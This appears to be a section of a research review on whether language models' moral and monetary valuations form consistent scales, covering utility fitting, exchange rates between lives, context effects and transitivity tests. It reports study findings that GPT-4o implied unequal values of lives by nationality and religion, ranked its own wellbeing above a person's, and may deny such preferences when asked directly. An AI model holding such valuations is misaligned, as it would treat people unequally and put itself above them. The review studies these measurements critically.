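Amounts inferred from a model's choices can also be unstable. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms, to be answered only "A" or "B". They then fitted a weight to each feature and to the price. Dividing a feature's weight by the price's weight gives the feature's value in money. By this measure, GPT-4o would pay 116 Hong Kong dollars for a harbour view. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the two rooms in every pair, the figure rose to 365. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure changed little, from 264 to 241.

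The values also depended on how a feature was described. A longer description of the view, with famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, nearly doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Some of that increase may be reasonable, since a view of a sunset is worth more than a view of a dock, but swapping the rooms gives no similar reason for the values to change.

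Some inferred amounts are consistent with one another. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports the payments that six models would accept on a user's behalf for various inconveniences. It defines the price of each inconvenience as the payment a model accepted half the time. For five of the six models, the prices of waiting an extra hour and walking an extra five kilometres, which takes about an hour, were similar.

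### From prices to moral amounts

The same tests apply to any moral number stated as an amount. If a model states that a theft is as bad as nine white lies and a broken promise is as bad as three, then a theft should be as bad as three broken promises. Exchange rates are multiplied along a chain, while price differences are added, but both checks test whether the stated amounts agree. Nobody seems to have audited moral amounts yet on the scale of Ford and colleagues' audit.

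These failure rates can't simply be applied to moral scores. A $30 mismatch has a definite meaning, but a three-point mismatch between moral ratings may not, since the steps on a rating scale need not be equal. Ford and colleagues' models were also guessing a stranger's tastes from very little information, while a moral score is usually meant to express what is right. And some moral views reject exchange rates altogether. Someone who believes that no number of white lies is as bad as a murder can refuse to give a number without being inconsistent.

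Evidence from people suggests that moral amounts may be less stable than moral ratings. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. The participants largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards were erratic. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade trace this difference to the scales in a companion article, *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*. The ratings ran from 0 to 6, while the dollar awards had no upper limit. The study shows that people who share a moral judgment can still attach very different dollar amounts to it, though it compared answers between people and not each person's own answers with one another.

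Language models may have an extra difficulty with sums of money. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a benchmark for predicting compensation awarded by the European Court of Human Rights, points out that standard training treats a number as a string of text. Training therefore does not naturally penalise errors in proportion to their size, such as an error of €500,000 compared with one of €5,000. The benchmark tests accuracy rather than consistency, so this is only a possible explanation for inconsistent amounts.

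A moral amount also depends on the standard used to set it. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models divided money among requests for aid. In the median model, the gap between requests citing structural causes and requests citing the applicant's own fault was $165. It rose to $280 when the prompt defined priority by need and to $381 when it defined priority by merit. Need and merit are different standards, so the amounts don't have to match. But if a question doesn't specify a standard, a model can use one for a separate valuation and another for a direct comparison. An audit of moral amounts would have to fix the standard first, or it would count some differences in standard as contradictions.

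### Ratings and comparisons from models that grade text

Most moral scores are ratings, not sums of money. The closest evidence on whether ratings agree with direct comparisons comes from models that grade other models' answers. Developers use the grading models either to score each answer separately or to pick the better of two.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines score-comparison inconsistency as a conflict between the scores a judge model gives two answers and its direct comparison of them. This happens if the answer with the higher score loses or ties in the comparison, or if the two answers get the same score but the judge prefers one. Avoiding these conflicts is a weaker requirement than cardinal consistency, since only the order has to match.

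GPT-4o's scores on a scale from 1 to 5 conflicted with its comparisons for 27.95% of pairs, compared with 23.32% for Llama 3.1 70B and 36.65% for Llama 3.2 3B. These are older models that don't reason at length before answering. The one reasoning model in the study, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, had conflicts in 58.75% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary Llama model of the same size. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

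Some of these conflicts come from rounding. With only five scores available, a good answer and a slightly better one may both get a 4, and any preference between them then counts as a conflict. *TrustJudge* addresses this by having the judge score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. Even on the five-point scale, averaging separates answers that would normally both get a 4. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5 for one answer, and 90% to 4 and 10% to 3 for another, the averages are 4.4 and 3.9.

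The remedy lowered the conflict rate to 14.89% for Llama 3.1 70B and 22.60% for GPT-4o, so rounding explains only part of the problem. Ties in the comparisons may explain more of it, because Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the answers, and a tie conflicts with any difference in scores. Averaging can't remove a lasting difference between the two formats. Ford and colleagues had already averaged 15 answers to each question, and the amounts their models stated still disagreed.

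Judges' inconsistencies are also concentrated in close pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models compare texts that people had already rated, then repeated each comparison with the texts in reverse order. They measured how often verdicts changed, not how often they conflicted with scores. Asked which of two school texts was easier to understand, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict in 96% of the pairs that people rated furthest apart but in only 66% of the closest pairs. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 96% and 57%.

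Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency in close pairs is mostly harmless. If two texts are almost equally good, a judge should be nearly as likely to pick one as the other, and a wrong pick hardly affects a ranking built from many comparisons. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in 9% of the closest pairs, yet its overall ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with people's. Across the models and the two sets of texts, the accuracy of the ranking was strongly related to consistency on distant pairs (0.90) but only weakly to consistency on close pairs (0.25), although these figures rest on 12 data points.

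The argument holds for ranking hundreds of texts, but it applies less well to a moral dilemma, which is usually a single choice between two closely matched options, with no other comparisons to offset a wrong verdict.

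## What exchange rates do a model's choices imply, and do they hold across settings?

Researchers who distrust the amounts that models state can instead calculate exchange rates from the models' choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used this method in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and found that GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The meaning of that figure depends on every step of the calculation.

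### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues showed a model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply with only the letter. They usually asked each question ten times, then swapped the outcomes and asked again. Suppose a model picks saving a forest over receiving a car in eight of ten tries when the forest comes first, and in seven of ten when it comes second. The forest's share is then 15 out of 20, or 75%. Because of the swap, a model that always answers "A" counts as ranking the two outcomes equally.

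The next step turns these shares into utilities, using a model of choice named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the value of an outcome varies from one moment to the next around an average, following a bell curve, and that the outcome with the higher value at the moment of asking wins. The chance of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is its variance. Φ is the normal cumulative function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. If both variances are 1 and the averages differ by 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the chance is about 76%. A difference of 2 gives 92%, and no difference gives 50%. The forest's 75% share therefore puts its average utility about 0.95 above the car's.

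With hundreds of outcomes, a computer searches for the averages and variances that make all the observed picks as likely as possible. Researchers don't need to ask about every pair, because comparing A with B also helps place A relative to every other outcome that B has been compared with. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities after each round of questions, then mostly asked about outcomes that were close in utility and had few comparisons so far. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version with every variance fixed at 1 and places 500 concepts on a scale with 12,500 comparisons, a tenth of the possible pairs.

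The fit also tests whether the choices are coherent. With variances of 1, if A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, A should beat C 92% of the time. If A beats C only 50% of the time, no set of utilities can reproduce all three results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which also tests whether models will work for outcomes they rank highly, checked its utilities in two more ways. It held out 5% of pairs to test the utilities' predictions, and it examined whether saving more members of a group got a higher utility than saving fewer.

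The more consistently a model picks one outcome over another, the farther apart the resulting scale places them. If the model picks the same outcome every time, that comparison alone can't show whether the model ranks it slightly or far above the other. Only comparisons with other outcomes, including some in between, can distinguish the two cases.

### What 23 models chose

Mazeika and colleagues applied this procedure to 18 open and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

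Larger models were more decisive, and utilities fitted on a single scale predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, the chance that choices among three outcomes were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers.

Another test used gambles. If the utilities form an interval scale, a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. Larger models came closer to this pattern, which is some evidence that the differences between utilities are meaningful, as well as their order.

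The fitted utilities also partly predicted answers outside the two-option format. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Linear probes, which are simple statistical models, could also recover the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so better in larger models. This shows that the activity contains the information, but does not establish that the model uses it to choose.

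These results show that the choices are far from random, but 500 mostly unrelated outcomes are an easier test of coherence than many versions of the same outcome would be. Nearly any process that separates disasters from gifts will rank an asteroid impact below a kayak and a kayak below a large fall in poverty. Few random triples from such a list include two outcomes of similar value. Coherence across the whole list therefore doesn't guarantee coherence among lives in different countries, because those lives have similar values on the scale.

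Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether superficial changes to the prompt altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one exact prompt, but estimating exchange rates requires more precision than ranking outcomes.

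### From utilities to lives

To calculate an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues included each good in several quantities, for example different numbers of lives saved in the same country. They then fitted a curve to the utilities of each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

*N* is the number of lives. The slope *a* is how fast utility rises as *N* grows, and *b* is the utility of one life, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. Because utility rises with the logarithm of *N*, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000.

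Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities match. Suppose that the curves for American and Japanese lives both have a slope of 0.5 and that the Japanese curve is 1.15 higher. One Japanese life then equals *N* American lives when 0.5 × ln *N* = 1.15, which makes *N* about 10. For curves with the same slope, the general formula is

exchange rate = e^(gap / *a*)

This calculation uses only the point where two quantities have equal utility, so shifting the zero of the scale or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the rate. But the rate depends exponentially on the utility gap, so a modest change in utility can multiply it. The table shows how many lives in one country equal one life in the other, for three gaps and three slopes. The percentages show how often the model would pick the favoured country when choosing between one life in each, if both variances are 1.

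| Slope | Gap of 0.80 (71%) | Gap of 1.15 (79%) | Gap of 1.50 (86%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.1 |
| 0.25 | 24.5 | 99.5 | 403 |

With a slope of 0.5, the exchange rate doubles from 5 to 10 when the favoured country's share rises from 71% to 79%. With a slope of 0.25, the same rise in share quadruples the rate.

The exchange rate depends on the slope as well as the gap. If a model hardly responds to the number of lives, its curve is shallow, and even a mild lean towards one country produces an enormous exchange rate. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from a weak response to numbers. These are different faults, and a model with the second might also fail to distinguish properly between saving ten and saving a hundred people in the same country.

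If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives compared, so a headline rate holds only for a particular quantity. Suppose the Japanese curve has a slope of 0.6 and the American curve 0.5, with the same gap of 1.15 at one life. One Japanese life still equals about ten American lives, but 100 Japanese lives equal about 2,500 American lives, or 25 for each Japanese life.

In Mazeika and colleagues' results, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both well above lives in the United States. It valued one atheist's life at about ten Christian lives. In a comparison that measured wellbeing in years of healthy life, it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues call these biases morally concerning and say they appear only across a large set of choices, since the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

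The logarithmic curve usually fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely. Mazeika and colleagues excluded any good whose mean squared error was above 0.05, but a good within that limit can still have a typical error of 0.22 in utility. At a slope of 0.5, an error of that size at one quantity changes the implied number of lives by a factor of about 1.6. Fitting the curve to several quantities averages out some of this error, but not any error they all share.

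The exponent is also why the robustness checks are weaker evidence for the rates than for the ranking. Suppose a set of utilities has a standard deviation of 1.2, and rewording the question shifts each good's utility independently, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The correlation between the old and new utilities would still be about 0.96. But at a slope of 0.5, shifting one country's utility by 0.35 doubles or halves its exchange rate with every other country.

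The wording of the question raises another doubt, because it asks which of two observed states of the world the model prefers, and the basic template doesn't state that choosing one outcome prevents the other. Someone might be happier to hear that one patient had survived in a country with few hospitals than that ten had survived elsewhere, and still refuse to let the ten die to save the one. When Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" lives, they treat a preference between two pieces of news as a decision about who survives.

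### Restoring a neutral answer

A model that has to write "A" or "B" can't answer that two lives are worth the same. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this restriction had produced the hierarchy of countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, using the 11 countries from Mazeika and colleagues' analysis. On one scale, the model could strongly or somewhat prefer either option or choose "No preference". The other scale left out "No preference". Khan and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, repeated the trials three times and averaged each country's ratings.

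When GPT-4o could give a neutral answer, it did so in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Without that option, its choices ranked some countries above others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the outputs are largely responses to the format and that it is risky to treat them as biases inherent in the model.

Mazeika and colleagues' method has a reasonable defence. Forced choice is a standard technique for measuring utility, in part because people often choose a neutral answer to avoid a hard question. The Thurstone model can also represent indifference, as a 50% chance of choosing either option. If GPT-4o had no preference between lives in different countries, such as Japan and the United States, its choices should split evenly across the two orders of the options, and every country should end up with the same utility. Indifference therefore doesn't explain a preference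 that persists when the options are swapped.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model gives the same letter in both orders of a pair of options, this can indicate indifference between them. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently picked the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. So GPT-4o's choices depended on the amount, and it favored a letter only when the options were close in value. Across many models, averaging the two orders also made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

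That evidence supports averaging more strongly than it supports indifference. Removing a preference for one letter should improve the fit whatever its cause, since the Thurstone model has no term for position. A model with a real but mild preference can also answer "A" in both orders if its bias toward the letter is stronger. Huang's finding that format matters most near a neutral stance is consistent with both indifference and a mild preference. The example also shows how imprecise the method can be, because these answers place the car's value only between $1,000 and $10,000.

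A consistent lean might also be only a tie-breaker. Someone forced to choose between two equally good charities may pick the more familiar name every time but be just as happy to toss a coin. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that forced comparisons record a clear preference and an undecided person's forced answer the same way. The paper adds that the two may not deserve the same moral authority, and that it may matter whether the person was torn between important considerations or thought the difference too small to care about.

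Varying the number of lives would help to show whether a model prefers one nationality or only uses nationality to break ties. A model that only broke ties this way would pick two American lives over one Japanese life, and its exchange rate would be close to one. Tie-breaking could produce a rate of ten to one only if the model also responded weakly to numbers. Khan and colleagues didn't vary the numbers, and they averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, a difference they acknowledge. Their experiment shows that GPT-4o endorses equality when given that option, but they didn't recalculate the ten-to-one rate.

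The neutral answers need the same scrutiny. A model that had learned to avoid ranking nationalities would choose "No preference" regardless of its forced choices. A useful follow-up would offer a choice between one life in one country and ten in another, with "No preference" still available. Picking the ten would suggest that the model's earlier neutrality reflected a belief in equal value, while staying neutral would point more toward a refusal to compare.

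Which format is more useful depends on what the model will have to do. A chatbot that can decline to rank two patients by nationality will probably behave more like a model tested with a neutral option. If a system has to put one patient first, the lean in its forced choices could decide cases that are otherwise equal.

Researchers also differ over what to do when a model declines to choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an unusable answer as half a vote for each option, which pulls the two utilities together. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* drops refusals from its fit, so the ranking uses only the comparisons that the model answered. If a model refuses mainly when it values two options equally, dropping the refusals removes the best evidence that it does so.

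The dashboard applies a successor to Mazeika and colleagues' method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models give a brief reason before each choice, with their separate thinking mode off. The questions about countries ask which one the model trusts more as a force for good and whose growing influence it would welcome. Someone can trust one government more than another and still value their citizens' lives equally, so the results can't show whether GPT-4o's exchange rates persist in newer models.

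### The same choices inside different tasks

Typing errors and new labels are small changes compared with the range of tasks models do. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the deployment context, meaning the task a model is doing when it makes a choice. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or it had no writing task. In every context, it could reason for up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) before picking an option.

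The 50 outcomes covered human lives, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. Trhlik and colleagues asked about every pair ten times in each order in each of the five contexts, for a total of 122,500 answers per model. They then fitted separate utilities for each context.

The broad ordering of the 50 outcomes held across contexts. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so a model that put saving lives above receiving money in a news article nearly always did so in a Reddit post. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least one pair of contexts. That figure overstates how much the rankings changed, because five contexts make ten pairs and an outcome counts if it changed significantly in just one. On average, 21.9% of outcomes changed rank significantly between two contexts,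 and the average move was 2.5 places out of 50.

The changes were more common where the outcomes were similar. Only 7% of comparisons of world events changed significantly, compared with 24% for human lives and 34% for animals. The world events ranged from a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, and a change of genre is unlikely to reverse a preference between those two. The outcomes for human lives were preventing one death, or adding one healthy year of life, in each of seven regions. A model that valued the regions equally would have them nearly tied, so even a small effect of genre would reorder them.

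Trhlik and colleagues calculated the exchange rate between each pair of outcomes in five contexts by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's. For the median pair, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. The table gives this ratio for each model, along with the average difference between two contexts for the median pair and the value that the most unstable 5% of pairs exceeded.

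| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Highest rate ÷ lowest, median pair | Average difference between two contexts | Highest rate ÷ lowest, top 5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 | 1.30 | above 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 | 1.45 | above 10 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 | 1.52 | above 46 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 | 1.54 | above 155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 | 1.85 | above 76 |

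Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive. So models that are more coherent within one format don't seem to be more stable across settings, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

### What the 2.47-fold change measures

Dividing one utility by another requires a meaningful zero, and Thurstone utilities don't have one. Trhlik and colleagues chose "no change from the current state" as the zero in every context. This is a sensible reference point, but it makes the exchange rate between two other outcomes depend on how the model values the status quo. Suppose outcomes A and B have utilities of 2 and 1, so the rate is 2. If the model comes to dislike the status quo more, and nothing else changes, A and B might rise to 2.5 and 1.5. The rate falls to 1.67, even though the model chooses between A and B as before.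 Something like this may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which ranked the status quo much lower when writing a Reddit post.

Dividing by a utility near zero inflates the most extreme figures. If A has a utility of 2 and B's utility falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the exchange rate rises from 20 to 100. With variances of 1, that drop changes how often the model picks B over the status quo by only about two percentage points. The figures above 100 for Mistral Small 4 probably come more from small denominators than from large changes in its values. The median is much less affected, so 2.47 is a better summary than any of the extremes.

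The calculation can also hide changes because it drops minus signs. If B goes from slightly good (0.5) to slightly bad (−0.5), the exchange rate stays the same.

The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest also depends on the number of contexts compared. Between two contexts, the rate for the median pair differed by a factor of 1.55 on average. If the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve with that spread, the highest rate across five contexts should be about 2.5 times the lowest, which is almost exactly what Trhlik and colleagues found. Across ten contexts with the same spread, it would be about 3.3 times the lowest. The factor of 1.55 is more relevant for judging how far a rate measured in one setting might be off in another.

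Some of the spread is sampling noise, since five noisy estimates of the same rate would also differ. Trhlik and colleagues have good evidence that context has an effect beyond noise, but it comes from a companion experiment in which models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the instructions and 5% for changing the randomness of the answers. Because this experiment only compared countries, it doesn't show how much of the 2.47 would have remained if the context had stayed the same.

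Letting the models reason also seems to have increased the figure. When Trhlik and colleagues made Qwen3 30B answer without reasoning, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, its median ratio fell from 2.33 to 1.36. They interpret this as reasoning amplifying an existing effect. This may be because written reasoning gives the model room to adopt the concerns and tone of the genre.

The most important difference from Mazeika and colleagues' rates is that Trhlik and colleagues compared utilities rather than quantities. They divided the utility of preventing a death by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million, and the ratio varied 1.89-fold across contexts. They infer that the monetary value of a life can nearly double. That would follow only if utility were proportional to money, but fitted utilities usually rise much more slowly.

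Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 3.0, $1 million has 2.0 and $100 million has 2.4. Multiplying the money by 100 adds 0.4, so each tenfold increase adds 0.2. If the pattern continues, it takes five tenfold increases from $1 million, or $100 billion, to match the utility of preventing the death, although the ratio of utilities is only 1.5. If the utility of preventing the death rises to 3.2 in another context, the ratio grows by about 7%, to 1.6, but the equivalent sum grows tenfold, to $1 trillion.

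The 2.47 therefore doesn't measure how much Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates would change across contexts. A small denominator can exaggerate the instability of a ratio of utilities, while a shallow quantity curve can make the equivalent number of lives or dollars far less stable than the ratio suggests. To measure how the ten-to-one rate changes with context, researchers would have to refit the quantity curves in each context.

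### Incoherence or adaptation?

A person may make different choices in an essay for a teacher and a post for Reddit without having two sets of values. Trhlik and colleagues told the model to reason within the task, and the video script required it to speak in the first person as the user. Some of the changes may therefore reflect the model's prediction of what the user or the audience wants, rather than a change in its own preferences. They didn't try to separate the two, and they argue that the measurements depend on context either way.

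It may be reasonable for a model to adapt in this way, but if its picks express what suits a Reddit post, the fitted utilities measure that rather than values the model holds across settings. The version without a writing task isn't necessarily the true one either. In the utility experiment, it diverged from the other contexts more than any version except the Reddit post, and in the country experiment, the models' written reasoning without a task had a formal, essay-like style.

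Context can also supply a moral reason to choose differently. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death there when the context was the school essay. It did so for two regions when the context was the video script, and for none in the other contexts. An AI system that copies itself without control might cause many deaths, which could justify the ranking in the essay. An essay may also encourage a writer to consider long-term risks that a news article would leave out. But the risks are the same in both, so if they justify the ranking in the essay, they also justify it in the article, and at least one of the answers leaves out something relevant.

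It's harder to find such a reason for the relative value of lives in two regions to change. Writing for Reddit doesn't affect how much a preventable death in South Asia matters compared with one in Europe.

Questions of fact provide a cleaner test, because a model may reasonably tailor an opinion to its audience, but a correct answer should be the same in every genre. In their country experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models which of two countries had the higher life expectancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts, and Llama 3.1 8B's in four. Only Qwen3 30B showed no significant difference. The effect was small, though. Across the two factual traits, life expectancy and democracy, the gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries moved by only 0.4 places between contexts, compared with 1.9 places for matters of taste.

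## Do a model's moral choices fit one scale?

Exchange rates that differ between a school essay and a Reddit post could still come from a sound scale within each setting. But even within one setting, a model's choices may not fit any scale. To fit a scale of moral value, they can't run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and adding more of what makes an option good must never lower its rank. Adding up scores, as in the weighted sum for the painful truth, also requires the scores of single acts to combine predictably.

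### Circles and noise

No set of numbers can represent circular judgments, like those about the three military targets, because one target's number would have to be greater than itself. Circular preferences can also lose a person money, through what economists call a money pump. Someone who has C, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, would pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and would end up with C again and less money.

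Real choices vary from one try to the next, so researchers have to decide how much variation to allow. Wasson and colleagues used three standards:

- The weak utility model requires one ranking that the choices follow at least half the time for every pair.
- The high certainty model requires one ranking that the choices follow at least 90% of the time for every pair.
- The general random utility model allows a mixture of rankings, as if the chooser drew one at random each time.

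A mixture of rankings can fit choices that no single ranking fits. If the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The reverse happens when A always beats B and B always beats C, but A beats C only half the time. The ranking ABC fits these choices by the weak standard, but no mixture does, because every ranking in it would have to put A above B and B above C, so A would always beat C.

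### Choosing the worse of two wrongs

Wasson and colleagues tested five models in early 2026 with reasoning turned off. They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. One group of seven wrongs included a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike, and a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse.

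Seven wrongs make 21 pairs. For each pair, the model had to answer "1" or "2" to show which situation was morally worse. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer from the model's output, so they didn't need to repeat the question. They used six groups of wrongs, from the most to the least severe, and showed every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. The table shows how many sets met each standard.

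| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The choices fit a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets, far more than chance would produce. There are about 2.1 million ways to settle 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) form a ranking. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 came close, with only one circular trio of wrongs out of 35 possible. Coin flips would produce about nine.

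Some of the failures may be trivial. Because Wasson and colleagues tested exact probabilities, choosing one option 50.1% of the time counts as preferring it, and three such preferences can form a cycle. The mixture standard is just as strict. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, A has to beat C at least 98% of the time, so 97% fails.

Other circles look more stable. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 both produced a circle from the same three wrongs: someone interrupting a mayor's speech, someone telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general vowing never to buy American products. The circle appeared in both presentation orders, so a preference for the first or last option doesn't explain it.

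The more serious problem is that the rankings depended on which situation in each pair came first. Swapping the order in every pair changed the ranking or the circles in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 accounted for three of the four cases that stayed the same. In one order, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of seven wrongs and cancelling a blind date on sight as the second least bad. In the other order, these two wrongs switched places.

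The two rankings imply that Grok's more likely answer was the same number in both orders for 18 of the 21 pairs. Position therefore mattered more than content, yet neither ranking contained a circle. If researchers take pairs from a list and always show the earlier item first, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list's order, with no circles.

These results apply only to answers given without reasoning, because Wasson and colleagues could not extract the probabilities after a model had deliberated. They note that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate before answering. They also had to leave out Claude because it doesn't provide the probabilities.

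### What averaging creates

Researchers often pool a model's answers before looking for a ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Their rankings were nearly identical, with violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 individual sets did.

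For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Wasson and colleagues report the same for GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that its averaged ranking matched the ranking in one of the six severity groups, in both presentation orders.

Averaging a model's choices over both orders can make a mixture of rankings fit where none did before, but it can't undo an existing fit, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture. Suppose a model always chooses whichever wrong comes first. Across both orders, it chooses each wrong in a pair 50% of the time. An equal mixture of all possible rankings fits these averages perfectly, even though the model never compared the wrongs.

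With a single ranking, averaging can either create a fit or destroy one. The table shows an example of the second case.

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | A, B, C |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | B, C, A |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | None (circular) |

Averaging over presentation orders is meant to cancel position bias. But Wasson and colleagues averaged over the orders and the severity groups together, so their results don't separate this useful correction from the artefact. A ranking found this way may describe a general tendency, but it won't reliably predict individual answers.

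The averaged ranking may show only that the models agreed with people about which of these particular acts were worse, not how the models rank the principles. Wasson and colleagues warn that the wrongs in each group were not equally severe. People had rated the violations of physical care as worse than the violations of loyalty in all six groups. Ranking the seven principles by these human ratings, averaged over the groups, gives the averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini, except that liberty and emotional care swap places.

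People did better on a similar test. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. A stricter version that allowed few errors fit people's choices poorly too. The comparison favours people because researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated choices, so the test allows for sampling error, while the models had to satisfy the conditions exactly. Wasson and colleagues also cite the human study as an example of research that pools answers, and pooling helped four of the five models pass.

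### A test with menus of answers

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025), an earlier study, looked for consistency in a different way. It tested 39 models from October 2024 on five moral statements, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. A model could answer each from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

In each of 160 rounds, the model had to choose from 100 packages of five answers. The packages met a constraint that works like a shopping budget. In one round, for example, the five answers had to add up to 12, with one of them counted twice, so agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with another. The constraint changed from round to round, but the sets of packages overlapped, which made contradictions possible. If a model picks package X when Y is within the budget, it shouldn't pick Y in another round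 where X would have used less of the budget than Y.

Seror scored each model's consistency. A score of 1 means no contradictions, and a score of 0.4 means the contradictions disappear only if every budget shrinks to 40% of its size. He then compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus.

No model was fully consistent, and the highest score was 0.417. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of the random choosers, compared with about two expected by luck. Success had little to do with capability. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B was among the seven, while 30% of the random choosers did at least as well as GPT-4o and 88% did at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B.

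Seror concludes that the seven models behaved as if guided by approximately stable moral preferences. He also warns that the low scores partly reflect the design, because a random menu of 100 packages may leave out the one a consistent model would choose. Some models' answers didn't seem to be real choices: several models picked "Option 1" throughout, and one model's explanation was that it had selected at random because it had no personal preferences.

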